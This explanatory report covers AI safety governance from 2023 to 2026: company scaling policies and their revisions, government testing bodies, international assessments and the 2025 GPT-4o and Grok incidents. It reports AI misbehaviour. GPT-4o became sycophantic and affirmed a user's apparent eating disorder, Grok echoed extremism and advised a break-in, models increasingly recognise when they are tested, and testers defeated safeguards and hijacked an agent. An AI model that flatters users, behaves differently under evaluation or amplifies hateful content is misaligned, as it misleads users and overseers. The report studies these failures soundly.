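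| Who decides | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the rules; the chief executive and others meet in an emergency | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
| Who may change the rules | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership; the board can reverse the change | Not stated |

Anthropic's schedule calls for two rounds of tests over a sixteenfold rise in effective compute, OpenAI's for at least four and Google's for one. Anthropic and Google added the three-month rule because a model can improve after its main training, for example when engineers fine-tune it or give it new tools. OpenAI had a similar concern and avoided the name "scaling policy" because better algorithms can make models dramatically more capable without much more scale.

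The margin guards against a model crossing a threshold between two tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a test should trigger a warning when a model has about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below that level would have four times as much effective compute at the next test, or about 67% of the dangerous amount (4/6). The remaining margin allows training to continue for a while during testing.

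Google also wanted its alarm to go off at least sixfold below a threshold, but it allowed a sixfold rise between tests. In the worst case, a model that fell just short of triggering the alarm in one test would reach the threshold by the next one. Google could have prevented this by setting the alarm lower, and it did promise an "adequate" margin, but its published numbers alone did not guarantee one.

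These calculations assume that testers know how much more effective compute a model would need to get from its current test results to a dangerous skill, which is hard to know if skills appear abruptly.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to show early signs of self-replication. Anthropic counted any ability that someone could add for less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole a model could easily remove its trained reluctance to help with dangerous requests.

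Anthropic planned its response and review in advance. If a test triggered a warning, the company would activate the next level's safeguards or, if they were not ready, pause training. Staff would then work out whether the test had been set too cautiously. If it had, they would write a new test and update the policy before resuming training. If the model had already crossed the threshold, they would lock down access to it, consider deleting it and investigate how the mistake had happened.

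OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical risk in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Testers rated each model once without safeguards, using versions tuned for the dangerous task, and once with safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI could also apply these restrictions when it forecast that a model would reach a higher level, which gave staff time to strengthen security if the forecast was good.

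A dedicated team at OpenAI sent monthly reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders chose the group's members and could decide without a recommendation, so the group could not block a release by delaying its advice. The board could overrule the leaders. Like OpenAI, Google set thresholds in four areas, but it covered AI research instead of persuasion. Google described its framework as exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025.

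### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic was the first to report how well it had followed its own testing schedule. Its public change log includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic admitted that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. It judged the danger small because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

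Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that month, kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Testing began with a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one fully tested. If so, testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and informally forecast how it would perform by the next full round. These forecasts replaced the fixed sixfold margin. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now made the final decision, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, before a release.

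In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, and its staff were relying on more subjective judgments than they liked.

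Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It argued that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards regardless of what others do.

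The original policy was stricter. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the dangers of other companies' models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The one exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its threshold for automated research depends on the pace of progress, not on a list of tasks. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would produce two years' progress in one, or about 81-fold growth (9²).

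### OpenAI's and Google's revisions

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. It wanted to concentrate on the most important risks, define more strictly what counted as enough protection, and give staff clearer instructions. It also planned to use more automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models.

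Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged to be high risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The earlier rules also allowed it to release a model with dangerous underlying abilities, but only if safeguards brought the model's risk rating down to medium.

The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, so the minimum set by this condition depends on the safeguards of the least careful competitor.

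OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It planned to deal with them through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI's earlier definition of critical risk had included a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model would surely be dangerous, even if other rules are better suited to ordinary political advertising. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the greater attention to models that might act against their developers inside the company, but described the safeguards as badly underspecified.

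In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices met new laws in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. That August it applied the framework to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of tests, staff concluded they could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. The company also added new reviews after an incident in July.

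Google's revisions mostly widened the list of dangers. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. That September the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company had also expanded its oversight of models that only its staff use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the changes as an evidence-based attempt to stay ahead of emerging risks, building on work with outside experts.

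By April 2026 Google had dropped the sixfold trigger. It now fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, with some exceptions for small, low-risk trials. For later versions, staff check for meaningful new abilities that might undermine the original safety case, and repeat the full assessment only if they find any. This covers improvements that effective compute might not reflect, but it relies more on staff judgment.

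The April version also introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and recommended stronger protection against theft. When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but its section on governance as thin. Google says that an "appropriate governance function" approves releases, but does not identify its members.

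### Correction or convenience

Critics accuse companies of loosening their rules when following them becomes burdensome. The timing of one change at Anthropic supports this criticism. On 14 May 2025, the company amended a footnote so that its level 3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. In 2023, it had also promised that states could not steal such a model without significant expense, but the 2024 version of its rules excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

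The February 2026 rewrite went further because it affected the policy's central promise. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It had warned that details would change, but critics argue that if it had meant to pause only if other companies did too, it could have said so from the start.

Defenders of the changes reply that the early rules were guesses, as the companies admitted at the time. Anthropic compared its policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and OpenAI called its estimates of risk levels speculative. The research organisation GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

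This is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to drop the sixfold margin, since nobody could measure that margin and a precise number would have given readers false assurance. The defence is less convincing for the change to the testing interval. Anthropic had missed its deadline by three days and responded by adding three months, when a much smaller extension or an earlier start would have covered the delay.

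The changes about rivals rest on a judgment about competition rather than on the correction of a bad measurement, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The judgment may be right, since a pause by one careful company could do little good if less careful ones overtook it. But a company that reaches this conclusion can keep selling its newest models, and outsiders can see little of the evidence about its competitors. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others as justification, and all may end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

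GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must publish its analysis of the competition, though it may redact sensitive parts. OpenAI must announce any adjustment it makes in response to rivals. Google treats rivals' safeguards as one of several considerations and has not promised to announce when they affect its decision.

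## 2023 to 2026: regular assessments by governments and scientists

In 2023 the leading AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, ran most of the tests and chose which results to publish. Governments had little evidence of their own. Twenty-eight countries and the EU belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, which had researched a range of AI issues, but ChatGPT's release made studying the most advanced systems seem more urgent. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, describes this change. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where it commissioned a scientific report for governments. That month it also set up an institute to test models itself.

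### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs the report, and the British institute helps run its secretariat. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, appeared six months after the summit with contributions from 75 experts.

Independent experts write the report and have full discretion over its content, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. Participating countries, the EU and the United Nations each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The 2024 panel included Britain's chief scientific adviser, an official from the US Department of Commerce and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Panel members helped set the scope and later commented on the full draft, but they had no veto.

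In climate science, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve each summary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Their approval gives the findings political weight, but Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes five to seven years, at least as long as the gap between reports of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study.

For the 2026 edition, specialists outside the writing team reviewed early drafts of the parts they knew about. The advisory panel, 18 companies, about 30 civil-society organisations and a group of senior researchers then reviewed a combined draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

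The writers do not have to settle every disagreement. In 2024 they reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Panel members can also object to the report as a whole, as Ireland's representative did in a short published dissent that called its general tone "excessively negative". This method records outlying opinions, which the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study did not do, but it does not show how many experts held each view or how confident they were.

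The interim report also gave some forecasts as ranges. If recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much training computation as the largest models published in 2023, and their training methods would be 3 to 20 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these figures give a 120- to 2,000-fold increase in effective compute. This range fairly reflected the uncertainty, but it was so wide that it would be hard to say whether a particular model had arrived ahead of trend.

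### A faster timetable

The first full report came out in January 2025 and was already slightly out of date. Work on its chapters had stopped on 5 December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front of the report, but there was no time to revise the chapters.

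Later that year Bengio, the report's chair, concluded that an annual report could not keep up with the field. Without waiting for a new international mandate, he introduced shorter "Key Updates" between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The next full edition appeared in February 2026. The gap between publications had fallen from more than eight months to less than three. Each update can cover only a few subjects, but the change gave governments a recent summary to work from.

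The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It covers "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It also draws on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute. Using these partly addresses the complaint that the earlier text recorded opinions too vaguely to check.

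Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the length of tasks agents can complete doubles in about seven and a half months or less. They also warned that safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised that they were being tested. This may make the risks harder to measure than the task lengths.

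The United States, which has jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies, had a representative on the 2024 panel but not on the 2026 one. According to Bengio and colleagues, the 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. China took part in both panels. American companies and academics still contributed to the 2026 edition, but the US government had no official part in the review.

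### Testing in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff run their own capability evaluations, while the international report summarises other people's research. The institute cannot legally require companies to provide their models, so it depends on voluntary agreements with them.

The agreements took time to work. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release, although at Bletchley they had supported such testing. Two months later Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperation has since become fairly routine, but a company can still refuse access or provide it too late for a thorough test.

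For two years the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with other parts of government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 models. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was the institute's first public account of the trends, and the government presented it as a way to counter hype and misinformation.

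The clearest trend was in hacking. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of hacking task they could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. The testers found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system they examined, but the expert time they needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

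In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the doubling time in the hacking trend had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier projections. Its staff had given similar tasks to one model after another, so they could see the change in their own results without relying on a company's description of its product. The hacking tasks are a narrow set, however, and faster progress on them does not prove that models are improving as quickly at everything else.

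### Testing in the United States

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

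The agreements are voluntary and let officials test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can use classified facilities. By May 2026 the agency had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its announcement did not include any results.

CAISI has published detailed findings about Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

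For the DeepSeek comparison, CAISI combined benchmarks from five fields into a capabilities index, which gives each model a single score that accounts for task difficulty. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger one has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. On a harder task, the same difference would raise a 10% chance to 25%.

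Officials can use the estimated lag to plan roughly how long they have before a skill first seen in a restricted American model becomes available to anyone with enough computing power. But eight months is an average over many tasks, and an open model may catch up much sooner in a particular dangerous skill.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second route to testing before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after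 consulting other officials.

A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model early, for example to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The access period therefore ends at this early release, which may come before the public one. The order sets no minimum period. It also states that this section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, so officials who found a serious danger could warn the company but could not use the order to stop a release.

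The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Trump had declined to sign an almost identical order less than two weeks earlier, over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The earlier draft differed mainly in giving the government 90 days. The firm also asks whether officials might use a voluntary review to put pressure on developers. A company that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to refuse the review.

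The administration did not publish the framework that sets out the detailed rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who knew about White House meetings, reported that the framework covered only closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

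Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will receive. But by then the company has usually set a launch date, and its own staff may have used the model for some time. Excluding open models leaves a larger gap, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model if someone discovers a danger after release. People who want to protect small developers from bureaucracy may still think the exclusion worthwhile.

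Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published their hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, making the scores meaningless, and foreign governments could learn which attacks most worry the United States. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who reviews a model or how a company can appeal. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

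### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, seeking to bring in many more countries. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Like the Bletchley report, it summarises existing research and does not prescribe policy.

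The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It asked them for one summary report a year, to be presented at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The members may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had recommended that governments help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists continued to produce a separate annual report on advanced AI. They thought a purely scientific panel inside the UN might say too little about the most serious risks and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The UN instead chose a panel of scientists that reports annually. This panel can work faster than the climate panel, but governments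 may find its conclusions easier to ignore because they did not help write them.

### Who should judge the evidence

Critics of the present arrangements want the people who assess AI to be independent of the companies that profit from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that know the details of the American framework, which the public cannot read. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the smaller firms that build open models were also largely left out. The Federation of American Scientists argues more broadly, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that people should not have to trust AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" when they could ask for evidence they can verify.

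An assessor that is independent of companies may still depend on a government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the administration had pushed out a new director of CAISI, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government, and its duties include tracking international competition in AI. Readers outside the United States may reasonably want someone else to check its measurements, although none of this shows that they are wrong. The international report has a milder version of the problem, since Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain alone set the report's procedures and that most of the countries involved were wealthy.

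Those who want companies involved reply that outsiders lack the information needed for a proper assessment. Companies hold the newest test results, the records of how people use their models and much of the technical knowledge needed to interpret both. The interim report relied on published sources and had no way to use confidential data. Bengio also found that companies often denied independent auditors the access they needed for a rigorous assessment. A panel with no industry contacts might be impartial but know little about the models that companies are about to release.

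Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect confidential data from several companies, remove commercially sensitive details and pass the results to scientists. Governments could require companies to report certain facts and protect those that did so honestly from some legal consequences. This seems the most promising answer, because companies can supply data without controlling how others judge it. But without a legal duty to report, a company could still choose which facts to supply, and the intermediary might not know what was missing.

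### Effects of testing and consultation

The best evidence that outside assessors have changed anything comes from testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had also reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and some of these reports led to changes. In these cases the testers found specific faults that the developer had a strong interest in repairing.

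According to Bengio and colleagues, extensive consultation also led them to narrow the scope of the international report's 2026 edition, partly so that it would complement the UN panel's work. The Carnegie analysis had proposed a similar division of labour, though Bengio and colleagues do not credit it. The effect of individual reviewers is harder to trace, because the report names the organisations that commented but does not publish their comments or the writers' replies, whereas the climate panel publishes both. No documented change followed from Ireland's complaint about the tone.

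Requests for a more open American framework have had little visible effect. On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. A coalition of groups from the left and right also called for the framework to be published. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

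The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

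## 2025: faulty releases and changed launch reviews

Government institutes test AI models mainly for dangerous skills such as hacking. Most chatbot updates add no such skill, and usually only the company that makes them reviews them. In 2025, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each released changes that made a popular chatbot behave badly, and reversed them within days. Each company then explained what had gone wrong and promised to improve its reviews.

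### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to go with the hunger pangs, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

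OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an update. Engineers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts. They test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model.

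The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the totals are

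candid answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

and the flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.29. Let w start at 0.20, and let two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.05. Each team tests its own change and finds the candid answer still ahead, by 0.70 to 0.675. With both changes w reaches 0.30, and the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither team saw anything wrong.

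### The tests it passed

OpenAI's staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers talked to the new version in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests covered requests from malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, staff gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

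The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made that work part of the launch review. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, mainly to track progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was little help with sycophancy because it concerns dangerous abilities, and the company had removed persuasion from it that month.

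The A/B test was also partly circular, because OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and then took their approval as a sign that the training had worked. A model that has become too agreeable will probably do well on such a test.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good numbers and launched the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI did not report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If that happens often, always following their instincts would stop many good releases.

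### Discovery and withdrawal

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did little to announce it. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduced the release note, which mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and better guidance of conversations. Users soon found the changes obvious, and over the weekend they complained and compared examples online.

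By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from these complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The edit quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

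OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and listed some general remedies. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but he compared the company's longer account of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service outage. The longer account was more useful to other developers than Microsoft's apology for Tay, because they could check whether their own reviews had the same gap.

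### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch. It committed to stopping a release based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the doubts in April could have been enough to stop the release. However, OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, how serious their concerns would have to be or who would decide.

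The best early evidence of whether the promises were kept is the GPT-5 system card, a document from August 2025 in which OpenAI describes the model's safety tests.

| Promise in May 2025 | Later public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 system card gives results |
| Let behavioural problems block a launch | The card also covers hallucination and deception, but sets no score that would have stopped the launch |
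| Give more weight to spot checks by experts | Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the weighing happens in internal discussions |
| Invite volunteers to an early "alpha" test | OpenAI promised this only for "some cases", so a launch without one does not break the promise |
| Improve automated tests and A/B experiments | OpenAI measured sycophancy in both for GPT-5 |
| Test more fully whether models follow its published principles | The sycophancy test covers one of those principles |
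| Announce subtle changes and explain known limitations | In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy |

On OpenAI's automated test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for subscribers. OpenAI had added the missing test, but it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the low test scores may partly reflect what that scoring method can detect.

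In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. Its researchers had been studying this in April, among other subjects, but their work had not affected the launch review.

Withdrawing the April update could not have solved the whole problem, because people had described ChatGPT reinforcing users' delusions before its release. A New York Times article about people whose mental health had worsened after talking to the chatbot later prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to compare OpenAI's public statements with its actions. The earlier version of GPT-4o was more balanced than the one OpenAI withdrew, but that does not show it was safe for people in a crisis.

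### Grok's review in May

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. Its failures in 2025 came largely from the instructions around the model. An employee can change a system prompt in minutes, without training anything, and the new text can affect every conversation at once.

xAI had a warning in February. Users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, who said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it once users had pointed it out.

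At about 3:15 am on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. South Africa's government says there is no evidence of such persecution. Kachwala (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, that users noticed the same day and shared screenshots.

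xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes, according to the statement that IT-Online published. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work day and night.

These were sensible measures, but xAI did not say who had made the change. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that the wording did not even establish that the person was an employee. The person's role affects which remedy would work, because access controls can stop a junior engineer from skipping a review, but an executive who can override them needs some other check.

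The researcher Renée DiResta thought the published prompts might be useful, or might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as they embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they had manually adjusted a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, and to keep audit trails of the model's output.

### Grok's failure in July

Less than two months later, Grok failed much more badly. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". That weekend, the company also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave advice on breaking into a user's home. It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from sixteen members of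 Congress (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

xAI apologised and gave a fairly detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Late on 7 July an update to related code had accidentally restored some old instructions. They told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the conversation engaging. When Grok replied to an extremist post, it therefore tended to echo the extremism. Staff found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions and observed what changed. The update had been live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot, about as long as Tay lasted in 2016.

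The ablations are reasonable evidence that the old lines were at fault. They do not show how much the newer line about political incorrectness contributed, since it encouraged similar responses. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of the House that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the underlying model had not changed, according to Jewish Insider.

If Lim was right, xAI could not have found the fault by testing the model alone. It needed to test the whole product, including the code that assembled the instructions and the posts that Grok would read. The May reforms concentrated on people who edited the prompt, but the July instructions arrived by another route. The monitoring that xAI had promised in May also did not lead to a quick shutdown. Staff saw bad responses on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the bot until after 3 p.m.

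xAI deleted the old instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the worst replies, to confirm that the bot no longer responded in the same way. It also added monitoring and further tests before release. Replaying real cases is a good way to catch the same fault again, though it says less about the next one. The letter from Congress described "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's review, and asked which checks the company had actually introduced after May and whether the July update had gone through them. Lim's reply to the House members mentioned new testing protocols, but the passages that Jewish Insider published give little idea of what they required.

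xAI did keep publishing Grok's prompts, and this let outsiders follow some of the repairs. A week after the failure, Willison (2025) found a new instruction telling Grok to reach its own conclusions instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, because it had been picking up material about the "MechaHitler" episode from the web. xAI later extended that instruction to cover users who explicitly asked for such a search. The changes were visible and quick, but they dealt with one symptom at a time.

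### Failures in 2026

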